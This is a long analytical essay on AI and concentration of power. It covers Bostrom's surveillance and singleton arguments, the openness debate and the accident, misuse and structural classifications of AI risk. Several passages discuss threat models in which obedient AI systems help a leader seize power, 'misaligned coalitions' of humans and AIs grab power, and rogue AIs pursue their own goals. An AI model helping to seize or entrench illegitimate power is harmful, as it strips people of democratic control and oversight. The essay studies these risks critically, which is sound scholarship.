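Bostrom acknowledges that social control could protect despots from rebellion, and that surveillance could let an intolerant majority leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. A world government would be a single point of failure. If a sufficiently harmful ideology captured it, this could be "game over for political progress", because the regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative. In a footnote, he adds that rulers with AI police and robot workers could kill much of their own population without revolt or economic collapse. He thinks their incentive to do so would usually be weaker too, since they could hold power without killing and could easily afford to keep everybody comfortable.

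Bostrom considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused until an emergency, but he calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits it carries a risk even if nobody intends to turn the key. "Structured transparency" could reduce the risk by making the system work only with the permission of several independent parties and showing officials only the information they legitimately need. He also argues that a careful project started in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one started in a panic. He thinks a somewhat higher risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting for protection against mass destruction.

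Some readers have taken the paper as a call for mass surveillance, while others have replied that it only says what would be needed if the world turned out to be vulnerable. The text mostly supports the second reading. Bostrom calls his argument one reason among others, deliberately says almost nothing about the downsides, and declines to judge the overall balance. But some readers understandably remembered the freedom tag better than these qualifications, and the conclusion does ask people who can influence policing or global governance to consider that fundamental changes there "may be the only way" to achieve general stability.

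### Is it safer if everyone has AI?

The opposite policy would be to spread AI so widely that nobody could dominate. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom separates the control problem, roughly alignment, from the political problem of how to get the people AI empowers to use it for the common good. Publishing code and research would make the race closer and so make it less likely that one developer could monopolise the benefits, an effect he calls attractive.

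But openness would also make a singleton less likely, which Bostrom thinks "might be catastrophic" because nobody could then enforce cooperation on dangerous technology. He treats these as separate effects, since a singleton could reflect the wishes of billions of people or of a small group. A close race would also stop the leader from pausing to make a finished system safe. If that work took six months, a developer who did it might lose to one who skipped it. Bostrom judges that the overall political effect of a closer race would be to increase existential risk. He allows an exception for people who care mainly about those alive today, because for them, as with epsilon-magnanimity, it matters most that everyone gets at least some share.

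Openness might even help a small group take over. Bostrom illustrates this in a footnote with a simple model in which researchers need to find a certain number of key ideas, each arriving at random. Suppose a lone researcher has a 1% chance of finding any given idea in time. A team of a hundred has about a 63% chance. If three ideas are missing, the team is about 250,000 times as likely as the lone researcher to find them all, but if only one is missing, it is only 63 times as likely. Secrecy therefore favours big organisations, while publishing all but the last idea gives the lone researcher a real chance. Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic. The model also matters less if computing power is the main obstacle, in which case openness would tend to favour those who are already rich and powerful.

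### Can anyone build a guardian that nobody can capture?

The case for building a stabilizing power in advance depends on four premises:

1. Some future technology will make devastation extremely likely unless somebody can prevent its misuse almost perfectly.
2. Only near-total surveillance, authority over every state, or both can prevent it.
3. Nobody could build these powers in time once the danger was obvious.
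4. The powers would be less dangerous than the technology.

Bostrom argues for the second and third, leaves the first open, and does not claim to have established the fourth.

The second premise is weaker for some technologies than for others. Ćirković (2025), in *Metatechnological Mapping and the Ye Wenjie Effect*, proposes mapping in advance where the dangerous technologies lie and reducing the number of people who want to destroy civilisation. Both would be worthwhile, but cutting Bostrom's 7,600 people by 90% would still leave 760. AI may offer a better opportunity, because while advanced AI still needs large numbers of scarce chips, governments can monitor the chips and leave most people alone. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, lists the spread of hardware, better algorithms and the release of dangerous models among the developments that could leave governments unable to restrain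 AI. If advanced AI needed only a laptop, governments would have to monitor laptops, so waiting could make the eventual remedy much more intrusive.

Barnett recommends policies that would keep restraint possible while sacrificing relatively little today, and argues that caution is wise because people may not recognise the point of no return. This approach is much like conditional stabilization, but with a smaller apparatus.

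The third premise is the strongest. Everyone accepted that the danger of nuclear war was real, and countries have spent decades trying to reduce it, but the weapons are still there. Bostrom points out that a surveillance system would take years to build, whereas the warning could come only hours or days ahead. But the same shortage of time makes the system harder to oversee, because courts and parliaments would have little time to check that an emergency is genuine if it required action within hours.

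The critics' case is strongest against the fourth premise. A guardian able to stop any individual or state would be the most valuable target in the world to capture, and nobody outside it could undo the capture. The definition of a singleton that Bostrom and colleagues use includes the ability to "prevent any threats (internal or external) to its own existence and supremacy". A democratic world government could meet this definition, since an election changes the people in office without threatening the order itself. But if the safeguard works, the same ability would protect anyone who managed to cancel the elections, which would make totalitarianism robust.

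Requiring several parties to agree helps a great deal against ordinary corruption. Suppose ten independent bodies hold keys to the system and any six can switch it on. If each has a 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least six are is only about 0.015%. If each has a 95% chance of responding in time to a real emergency, the system will almost certainly work when needed. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes independence, as the example of the ten commanders did. A wave of fear or the super-persuader that Bostrom and colleagues describe could sway all ten bodies together. The engineers who run the system might also find a way to use it without any keys.

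The risk of capture grows over time. If a guardian has a 0.5% chance of capture each year, the total risk is about 5% over ten years and 39% over a century. Bostrom notes that a period of vulnerability can end when people invent a defence, so a guardian that disbanded at that point would be much safer than a permanent one. It would need a binding obligation to disband, which conditional stabilization does not include, and somebody able to enforce it, but a body that can overrule every state could probably ignore that obligation too.

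Bostrom's best reply is that a careful project could prevent a reckless one. This works if somebody would build a surveillance system anyway, because the choice is then between better and worse versions. It is much less convincing if the careful project is what makes the technology cheap and familiar, or if the next government inherits it. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, makes the general objection that "good intentions are not a governance system". The essay is about secretive AI companies, but the objection applies equally to a well-meaning hegemon.

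### The argument since 2025

Later writers still describe the dilemma but do not resolve it. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), one country or coalition could become a de facto world government by growing more powerful than everyone else combined, or major powers could agree to stronger global institutions to control the pace of change. With no rival states and AI helping to preserve the arrangement, its constitution might last for an extremely long time. A drafting mistake in it would matter far more than one in a national constitution that later generations could amend.

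*AGI and World Government*, an essay from the research nonprofit Forethought, argues that if AI progress is fast and concentrated enough, the first project to build artificial general intelligence will decide what happens next, and others will have to trust it to give power back. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* nevertheless tentatively recommends an international project. Such a project would be more likely to have a monopoly than regulated private companies would, which could reduce racing and leave more time for safety work. The essay acknowledges that centralisation could also lead to the concentration and abuse of power, and that the project would be less legitimate than one led by the United Nations, though more feasible.

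*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, cites Bostrom's 2019 paper and asks what minimal intervention in other countries would keep the world stable. Dafoe had asked for the least infringing arrangement seven years earlier, and the question was still open. The agenda suggests that after a successful American national project, people could leave the question to superintelligent systems. But the people who controlled those systems would then influence the advice on how far their own power should extend.

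Bostrom has since developed a less centralised option, the open global investment model, which he contrasts with proposals for a Manhattan Project or a new international organisation. *Open global investment comparisons and critique* reports his argument that the model would be robust because it relies on long-tested property norms rather than a newly designed institution. His working paper allows for additional international agreements. The model needs them if the world is vulnerable, because wide shareholding might stop one group from owning everything but could not stop a stranger from building a doomsday device.

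## Accidents, misuse and structure as classes of AI risk

By early 2019, most discussions of AI risk divided it into accidents and misuse. Accident risk is harm from an AI system behaving in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. Misuse risk is harm from a person who uses AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent. An extreme case is a stranger who builds a doomsday device. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued for adding structural risk, which arises because AI changes incentives and environments, or because these shape how people build and use AI.

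### Looking past the last step

Zwetsloot and Dafoe complained that analysts of accidents and misuse tend to look only at the last step before a harm, either the person who abused the technology or the system that failed. Policymakers then concentrate on that step too, by keeping dangerous tools away from criminals, asking engineers for more reliable software and punishing offenders to deter others. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought these measures were useful. But the chain of causes is often much longer, and it offers more chances to intervene.

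Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the First World War as their historical example. According to one prominent interpretation, Europe's railways helped to start the war and to widen it. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, so a country that waited for diplomacy risked being unready when its neighbour attacked. The trains ran as designed, and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, so the example illustrates a mechanism but doesn't prove that it caused the war.

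Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the misuse, accident and structural perspectives by considering whether changing one agent's behaviour would have removed much of the risk. An analyst of misuse imagines a malicious person with different motives or no access to the technology, while an analyst of accidents imagines a more careful engineer. Someone taking the structural perspective assumes that in many situations the risk would stay about the same after either change. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that it may be more useful to ask why an avalanche's slope became so steep than what set the avalanche off.

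In a hypothetical case where 50 hikers cross a steep slope and each has a 5% chance of starting an avalanche, the chance that at least one does is about 92%. Keeping one hiker at home barely changes that, but on a gentler slope, where each hiker has a 0.5% chance, the chance of an avalanche falls to about 22%.

The test can mislead when two people each do enough to cause the harm. If two generals plot separate coups, either of which would succeed without the other, arresting one still leaves the country with a military government. That is because the second general's coup succeeds, and incentives may have had little to do with it. *AUDITA* (2026), which proposes a way to trace the causes of accidents involving several AI agents, finds this flaw in methods that remove one cause at a time. Elsewhere in their article, Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether AI could push even "well-intentioned and competent"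 decision-makers into risky choices. Their question suggests a better test, in which a danger counts as structural if it would remain after everyone involved was replaced by decent, capable people with the same incentives.

### Effects in both directions

The structural perspective covers AI's effect on the world and the world's effect on AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's first example of AI's effect on the world is nuclear deterrence. A country deters a nuclear attack by keeping enough missiles and submarines safe to strike back. If AI became good enough at processing sensor data to find these hidden forces, a rival could destroy them first. A government that feared losing its weapons would then have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. The resulting war might not involve AI, but AI would have made it more likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not claim to know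 how plausible this is.

Cyber operations could work in a similar way. States already feel pressure to break into each other's networks before a conflict starts, and that pressure would grow if AI helped attackers more than defenders. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also give three economic and social examples. AI could create monopolistic markets by giving big companies a growing advantage, displace workers by making machines a more attractive substitute, and erode privacy by making personal data easier to collect and sell.

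Even accurate software can do harm. Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues (2019), in *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues*, imagine an AI system that correctly predicts a 20% fall in maize yields in a region that grows 10% of the world's crop, a loss of only 2% of world supply. But growers who hear the forecast might hoard their maize, and exporting countries might ban exports, as some did in 2008. Prices could then rise steeply for the roughly 820 million people who already struggled to get enough food.

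Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate the world's effect on AI with a crash in March 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. Commentators first blamed the car's vision, but later investigations found that it had detected her early enough for its emergency brakes to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched those brakes off, fearing that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Better engineers might have helped, but anyone in the job would have faced the same pressure.

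The technology was more at fault than this account suggests. Nine months after the article appeared, the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that the software had never recognised the woman as a pedestrian. The car also had a safety driver who was supposed to take over in an emergency. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes such people as "moral crumple zones", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for workers who absorb the blame when a larger system fails. It finds the same pattern in accounts of Chernobyl that blame the plant's operators. An investigator who looks only at the last step before an accident may therefore punish the person who had the least influence over what happened.

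Within a country, regulators and courts can change such pressures by making every company follow the same rules. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this was much harder between countries, which have no legitimate authority above them. They quoted Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and the weapons' speed gave them an advantage. Each side could therefore build such weapons even if it would prefer that neither had them.

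One remedy would be a body strong enough to restrain every state, but somebody might capture it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend a milder approach, in which governments develop shared norms and institutions while relations are fairly calm. They cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals as evidence that rivals can agree. Neither treaty needed a world government, although the United States withdrew from the missile treaty in 2002.

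### What the article says about power

Zwetsloot and Dafoe never mention totalitarianism or authoritarian rule, although Dafoe's agenda had put robust totalitarianism first among its catastrophic risks less than six months earlier. They come closest when they briefly list monopolistic markets and privacy erosion among "potential negative socioeconomic outcomes". They attribute the loss of privacy partly to the ease of monetising data, which suggests they had advertisers in mind more than secret police. They later add in parentheses that privacy erosion could also be malicious, but do not say who might want it or why.

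Dafoe's 2019 slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, list "surveillance and control" among the challenges for domestic politics and "natural global oligopolies" among those for the international economy. A separate slide on structural risk names eight sources of danger, including competitive incentives, unclear responsibility and irreversible achievements, but not concentrated power. Dafoe connects these sources to the earlier challenges only by noting that competition makes many of the political ones worse.

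Dafoe's 2020 essay on the Future of Humanity Institute's website connects structural risk and robust totalitarianism more closely. He illustrates structural risk with the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change without any one person or group being clearly to blame. He also thinks a broad view of AI's effects on society makes global robust totalitarianism easier to see. This places robust totalitarianism closer to structural risk than to misuse, though Dafoe never explicitly classifies it.

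### A coup, an agency and a firm

Three invented cases show how well the classes cover the concentration of power:

- **The coup.** A leader orders obedient AI systems to seize power.
- **The agency.** A security service extends its surveillance every year without any plan to control the country.
- **The firm.** An AI company comes to dominate its market because bigger companies have lower costs.

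None of them is an accident, because the AI does what its owners want in every case.

The coup is a clear case of misuse. The usual remedies are to deny dangerous people access to powerful systems, build systems that refuse criminal orders, and punish offenders. But restrictions on access mainly keep out terrorists and fraudsters, whereas a head of government may command the systems lawfully. Punishment is also a weak deterrent, since courts can punish the leader only if the coup fails.

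A structural analysis would examine what made the order worth giving. If automated forces let any leader do without the consent of officers, removing one ambitious leader does little, because a successor could give the same order. The remedy is to change the command system so that several independent people must approve any use of the forces. But a purely structural account would underrate the influence of individuals. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Dafoe argued that technology opens a door and that military and economic competition "forces us through". He also said, however, that in crises a great deal depends on the character of a few individuals. In a coup, these could include the engineers who hold the codes.

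The agency is mostly a structural case. Suppose it monitors 1% of the population and expands by 20% a year. No single year's budget would look alarming, but after 20 years it would monitor about 38%. A new director would probably continue the expansion, because officials are more likely to lose their jobs for missing an attack than for collecting too much data. Suitable remedies would change those incentives, for instance by making surveillance powers expire unless parliament renews them, or by requiring an independent judge to approve each new source of data.

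Market competition explains little of this. Dafoe's 2020 essay gave privacy as a possible example of value erosion. A commenter objected that governments, which face little direct competition, have done much of the damage to privacy, and that consumers have willingly traded it for cheaper services. Dafoe defended the general idea in his reply but did not discuss privacy again. The commenter's point seems right for the agency, where the pressure comes from voters and ministers.

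A structural analysis of the agency misses the moment when a new government turns the system on its opponents. That is misuse, and it may require no new technology. Punishing the abuse afterwards would leave the cameras in place. Schim van der Loeff and colleagues describe a similar problem with Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used personal data from Facebook. The scandal centred on the illegal sharing of data, so using AI to target voters remained common and lawful.

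Monopoly among AI companies is the clearest example of a structural risk. In slides for a talk at a machine-learning conference, Dafoe suggested that AI industries might be natural global monopolies, because research is expensive, serving another customer costs almost nothing, and established companies have an advantage. If a system costs $10 billion to develop and $1 per customer to run, a company with a billion customers spends $11 on each, while a rival with 100 million spends $101. The leader can therefore charge less than the rival can afford to, whatever either chief executive's motives. Competition law, price regulation or a duty to share infrastructure could help.

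These remedies deal with the firm's power over its market. They may not prevent it from buying newspapers, or from making a government so dependent on its systems that ministers are afraid to refuse it anything. If its owners do this deliberately, many people would call it misuse, though it might be legal.

The case of the firm also shows a gap in the counterfactual test. Changing the behaviour of any one company would make little difference, but a competition regulator is also an agent and might be able to break the firm up. Similarly, Uber's chief executive could have told the engineers to put safety first. Applying the test requires a distinction that Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not draw, between people who respond to incentives and people who can change them.

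In practice, one case could lead to another if the firm sold its systems to the agency and a leader later used them for the coup. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo suggests classifying such dangers by who is trying to take power. He defines a "misaligned coalition" as any group of humans and AIs attempting to grab power illegitimately, such as a terrorist group or a law-breaking corporation. This category would include the coup, whether a person or a machine led it, but not the firm if it obeyed the law, or the agency if nobody there was trying to take power.

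### Are they really separate classes?

Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, argue that structure is mainly a perspective rather than a fixed category. One can ask which incentives made almost any accident or misuse more likely, so it makes little sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. It is more useful to ask how much changing the incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other measures. Later classifications also allow for overlap, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says its three categories are not mutually exclusive.

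Clarke and Whittlestone still found it useful to separate AI risks with structural causes, such as the Uber crash, from "non-AI" risks that AI partly causes, such as a nuclear war that starts because AI has exposed one side's submarines. They put increased surveillance and more monopolistic markets in the second group, and note that neither requires malice or incompetence. This supports treating the agency and the firm as structural risks, but it leaves open what happens once somebody decides to exploit them.

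A commenter objected to calling the Uber crash an accident, since the engineers had chosen to put appearances before safety. Clarke replied that the post had also mentioned their incentives, but then doubted the value of the categories. Harm can come from malice, incompetence or incentives, often in combination, and sorting cases by which of these "mostly" caused them now seemed to Clarke unnecessary and confusing. The commenter suggested using a scale from law that runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to pure accident. On that scale, the coup is intentional, while an agency director who knows that a future government might abuse the system is at least reckless. The scale is better than "accident or misuse" for judging individuals, but it cannot explain why one director after another behaves recklessly.

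The AI researcher David Krueger attacked the division more directly in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger 2023). He compared most existential risk from AI to climate change, because almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk to everyone else in return for a large personal benefit. He argued that "misuse" makes these people sound like villains, while "accident" excuses them by making an obvious danger sound unpredictable. His main objection was to presenting the two words as the only choices.

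Several readers disagreed about the terms. John Wentworth said that engineers usually associate an accident with an obvious risk that nobody dealt with. Rohin Shah pointed out that people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point. It matters for political power because a minister who spends years building a surveillance state could avoid blame by calling the cause structural. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines structural risks partly by the absence of any single agent at fault, but the Uber engineers could have been at fault even if most people in their position would have done the same.

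Steven Byrnes defended the original distinction as a way to explain AI risk to newcomers. Many people who hear that AI might kill everyone assume that someone would have to intend it, so it helps to have a word for disasters that the people who switched the system on did not intend. Rob Bensinger added that the distinction is clearer when one also considers outcomes other than extinction. He thought the risk of global totalitarianism was small but not negligible if researchers solved alignment. If a would-be dictator failed to solve it, the resulting disaster would count as an accident, because the dictator's plans would not affect what an uncontrolled AI did. On this view, whether a coup counts as misuse or an accident depends on whether the AI is obedient, which the leader might not know when giving the order.

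Another reader, Evan Murphy, thought misuse was still a good name for cases where people use aligned AI for bad ends. Krueger agreed to some extent but wanted to focus on human extinction, because lesser abuses easily become "too political" and make it harder to coordinate. If others did the same, most ways of concentrating power would drop out of the discussion, whichever class they belonged to.

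### Attempts to sort structural risks

One way to deal with the overlap is to treat the classes as answers to different questions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes each risk along seven dimensions. Accident and misuse differ in intent. Structural risk belongs to a separate dimension, linearity, meaning whether harm follows a direct path or emerges from feedback and interactions between many parts. A risk can therefore be both intentional and structural, and call for remedies of both kinds. Chin suggests customer checks and stronger security for intentional harm, and methods that safety engineers use to analyse whole systems for non-linear harm.

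Chin's dimension suits the coup, which is intentional at the end but may depend on years of gradual automation. It fits the firm less well, because the firm's advantage follows directly from its lower costs. That path is fairly linear, even though no individual's choice explains it. Chin's dimension describes how complicated the causes are, while Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test is whether any one person could have made a difference.

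Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, divides structural risk into three kinds. The first starts with social conditions, as when competition leads a company to release an unsafe model. The second starts with an AI system, as when social media recommendation algorithms make politics more polarised. The third is a feedback loop, such as an arms race in which each country's investment alarms the other into investing more. Kilian admits that this is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", because the companies in a race both respond to competition and create it.

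Kilian discusses power more than Zwetsloot and Dafoe did, naming it, along with trust and incentives, as one of three forces behind structural risk. In one feedback loop, a government hurrying to keep up with its rivals buys from the leading AI companies, which strengthens those companies and makes the government more dependent on them. Kilian calls this a subtle form of state capture. This is a useful addition because it shows how a firm could gain political influence without planning to. But Kilian also holds that most AI risks have structural causes, and a category that broad gives policymakers little help in deciding what to do first.

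It is particularly hard to know what to look for with structural risks, because there may be no obvious last step at which to stop them. In *What we're missing*, a post on the EA Forum, Justin argues that people have to understand these risks early and gives an example of how hard that is. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons worried that Britain would run out of coal, but he did not foresee that burning so much fossil fuel would change the climate and enrich aggressive oil states. Justin suggests tracking AI capabilities that are likely to be both transformative and troublesome, much as climate scientists track the causes of warming.

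Kilian proposes a structural risk index, which would score countries or the whole world on how fast AI spreads, how far businesses and armed forces adopt it, how good AI policy is, and how much people depend on it. Analysts could use the scores in simulations and war games. But the index doesn't directly measure who controls AI, and its closest measure is the concentration of talent. A country where one person controlled every AI system could score the same on spread, adoption and dependence as a country where hundreds of companies and public bodies shared control. To show the risk of a coup or of a company becoming too powerful, the index would also need measures such as market shares and the number of people who must agree before a government can use its automated forces.

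## Where later risk classifications put power concentration

Zwetsloot and Dafoe never had to decide whether AI-enabled tyranny was a misuse risk, a structural risk or both. Later writers who drew up general lists of AI risks put it in different categories. The choice matters because these writers often propose remedies by category, so a risk in an unsuitable category can end up with remedies designed for something else.

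### Despots among the criminals

In February 2022 a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk used the three classes to explain to a local effective altruism group how AI governance could go wrong. The researcher illustrated each class with a picture: paper clips for accidents, "some very bad men" for misuse, and a nuclear war for structural risk. The paper clips referred to a thought experiment about a machine that turns everything into them.

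The bad men were mid-twentieth-century totalitarian despots. The speaker worried, for much the same reasons as Dafoe, that capable AI would make such rulers harder to remove. The classification grouped despots with criminals and terrorists.

The speaker also placed risks from all three classes on a spectrum from racing to dominance. In a race, companies or states cut corners to stay ahead of each other. Under dominance, one company or state gets so far ahead that it makes huge decisions for everyone. The speaker thought the field had discussed dominance much less than racing, and suggested competition law and regulation for a dominant company and international constraints for a dominant state.

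These remedies target the powerful actor itself, which suits cases where that actor is a dictator or a monopolist. The historical example for states is less reassuring because it depended partly on protests, and a dictator can ban those at home. In the early 1950s, some American officials wanted to treat nuclear weapons like any others and use them in Korea, and protests in the United States and abroad helped to restrain the government.

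The speaker also praised Google employees who had protested against the company's work on a military project and on a censored search engine for China. The employees had influence because skilled AI staff were scarce, but that influence lasts only while the company needs its engineers.

### Misuse from above

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, divide these risks into malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs. They give "Concentration of Power" its own heading within malicious use and call it "top-down" misuse, in contrast to the "bottom-up" misuse of a terrorist who builds a biological weapon.

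They connect the two kinds by arguing that a government that fears terrorists might watch everyone closely and keep powerful AI in the hands of a trusted few. This overcorrection could lead to a totalitarian regime that AI then makes permanent. Bostrom had made a similar concession when discussing preventive policing.

Much of their account resembles Dafoe's 2018 entry, including the shift of power towards elites and leaders and the phrase "totalitarian backsliding". But they also address succession, on which Dafoe's agenda had least to offer, by arguing that AI systems are hard to "kill" and so could provide continuity when a dictator dies. The argument is only one sentence long and omits a difficult step. An AI adviser that outlives the dictator keeps the regime going only if the people or machines with weapons still obey it, and rival heirs might each try to reprogram it.

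Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that companies could use AI to manipulate customers and drown out citizens in politics, and that today's values could become locked in. They point out that AI systems trained in the 1960s would have absorbed moral views that many people now reject.

Their remedies fit the terrorist much better than the dictator. They propose:

- stricter controls on AI that could help to make biological weapons;
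- limits on access to dangerous systems, such as identity checks on customers and export controls on hardware;
- research on detecting unusual behaviour online, such as new disinformation campaigns;
- legal liability for companies whose general-purpose AI does harm.

Customer checks do not apply to a government that runs its own model, and a secret police force would benefit from a better detector of unusual behaviour. Liability could restrain a company, but only while the courts are independent and the company obeys them.

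Access limits still do a lot of good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred hostile outsiders each have a 0.1% chance of using a model to seize power, while the head of the company that built it has a 5% chance. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is about 14%. Screening that stops 99 of the outsiders cuts it to about 5%, but nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the head of the company, whom screening does not affect.

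Screening could even strengthen the insider's position, because it leaves fewer people with comparable tools. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that keeping powerful AI in a few hands might reduce terrorism but worsen inequalities of power. They want a balance between access to AI and governments' powers of surveillance. Their ideal outcome, or "positive vision", includes strong checks and balances, democratic control of the most dangerous systems and a minimum of monitoring, but they do not explain in that chapter how to achieve it.

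### A harm that the developer intends

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* has four classes: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Dafoe, who had moved to the company from Oxford, is one of its authors. The definitions depend heavily on what the developer wants:

- In misuse, a user deliberately causes harm with the AI system "against the intent of the developer".
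- In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
- In a mistake, the AI system does not know that its actions will lead to harm the developer did not intend.
- Structural risks are harms that no human or AI intends.

The four areas cover only some versions of the earlier invented case, in which a leader orders obedient AI systems to seize power. If a general tricks a company's model into helping, that is misuse. But if the company decides to seize power, or willingly helps a president to do so, the case is not misuse, misalignment or a mistake, because the developer intends the result. It is not structural either, because somebody plans it. The paper states that its four areas are not exhaustive, so this is no contradiction, but the classification leaves out the people with the best access to the technology.

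People in the same company can have different aims. A chief executive who secretly acts against the company's own rules looks more like a misuser, and one of the proposed security measures would help by limiting how many people can access a model's weights on their own. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it without the company's safeguards.) This limit would be much less useful if the few people who kept access were the ones plotting.

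*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* discusses power under two categories of risk. Under misuse, it warns that AI may concentrate power in whoever controls it. Under structural risks, it mentions that AI enables "unprecedented surveillance and stability of dictatorship lock-in". The second placement is odd because dictators generally intend to stay in power, which fits misuse better.

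The authors then leave structural risks out of scope because these problems often need new norms or institutions, which an AI developer cannot easily supply, and might first need a broad political discussion about what would count as a solution. This is a fair decision for a paper about engineering, and the authors call the problems serious. They also expect better alignment techniques to help, since governments could then require models to follow rules that are hard to state precisely. Still, they describe in detail how to test models for dangerous abilities, train them to refuse harmful requests, monitor users and prevent theft, while they give the lock-in of a dictatorship only part of one sentence and no remedy of its own.

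Some writers treat domination by humans as misuse without relying mainly on access controls. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that even AI aligned with human goals would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. They think alignment without this side effect is possible in principle, and they consider good governance especially important. Work on misuse therefore need not focus on customers, although DeepMind's narrower definition leads to that focus because it defines misuse by whether the user acts against the developer's wishes.

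### A risk or a risk factor?

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), an early edition of what became the International AI Safety Report, has a class for malicious use and separates risks from "cross-cutting risk factors". A risk combines the probability and severity of a harm, and a risk factor is a condition that contributes to several risks.

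Concentrated power could be either a harm in itself or a factor that makes other harms more likely. If one company supplies all of a country's AI, its owners might come to dominate the government, which is itself a harm. Depending on one company also makes other harms more likely, because one flaw could affect every hospital and bank at once, and a regulator might not dare to shut the company down. Calling concentrated power a factor makes these connections easier to see, but a factor has no probability or severity of its own under these definitions, so it could drop out of any ranking of risks.

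The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with its overlapping categories, leaves room to treat concentrated power under more than one heading.

### Eighth out of twenty-four

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) made it possible to count how often lists of AI risks include power. By March 2026, its database, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), contained 1,725 risks from 74 documents, sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The subdomain "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" appears in 41% of the documents, or about 30, making it the eighth most common subdomain.

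| Subdomain | Share of documents |
|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 51% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 49% |
| Inequality and worse employment | 44% |
| **Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits** | **41%** |
| Environmental harm | 38% |
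| Competitive dynamics | 21% |
| Risks from many AI systems interacting | 7% |

Power centralization also accounts for 4% of the individual risks, about the share it would have if all 24 subdomains were the same size. By these measures, it has not been neglected in general lists.

The 41% probably overstates how many of the documents are concerned with domination. The subdomain includes unequal access to AI because of language, paywalls or poor internet connections, so a document can count without mentioning political control. The figure also errs in the other direction, because Slattery and colleagues put each risk only in the most relevant subdomain and have separate subdomains for surveillance and weapons. A document that described a police state purely in terms of cameras and propaganda might not count towards the 41%. The technologies that Dafoe listed together in 2018 are now spread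 over several headings.

One reviewer coded each risk, following the original authors' wording and consulting the team where necessary. Nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would sort the risks the same way. The team started with an existing classification of risks from language models, which had a class for environmental and socioeconomic harms, and revised it when risks did not fit. This may be why AI-enabled totalitarian rule is in the same domain as emissions from data centres. The team also coded the overview by Hendrycks and colleagues under power centralization, which moved a danger originally classed as malicious use into socioeconomic harms.

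The subdomain's description mentions that censorship and surveillance could foster a totalitarian regime that would be extremely difficult to dismantle. Its source for the rise of such a regime is a 2018 report from the insurance company Allianz. Neither Dafoe's agenda nor the article by Zwetsloot and Dafoe is among the 74 documents. Slattery and colleagues also excluded commentaries and works about a single category of risk, so their figures measure how often power appears in general lists, not how much specialised research exists.

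The main placements compare as follows:

| Source | Where domination goes | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge talk, 2022 | Misuse, and "dominance" across all classes | Competition law, regulation, international constraints |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Own heading within malicious use | Mainly access limits, detection and liability |
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | Partly misuse, partly structural risk | Controls on users; structural risks out of scope |
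| Slattery and colleagues | Own heading within socioeconomic and environmental harm | None, since the database only sorts risks |

Classifying domination as a separate risk evidently does not guarantee separate remedies for it. The Cambridge speaker, who had no separate class for it, came closest to suitable remedies by asking what could restrain the dominant company or state.

### Who is supposed to deal with it?

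Structural risks may also end up as nobody's responsibility if engineers leave them to policymakers and no particular policymaker takes them on. The DeepMind paper is an example of engineers leaving these risks to policymakers. A survey of expert opinion gives a more complicated picture.

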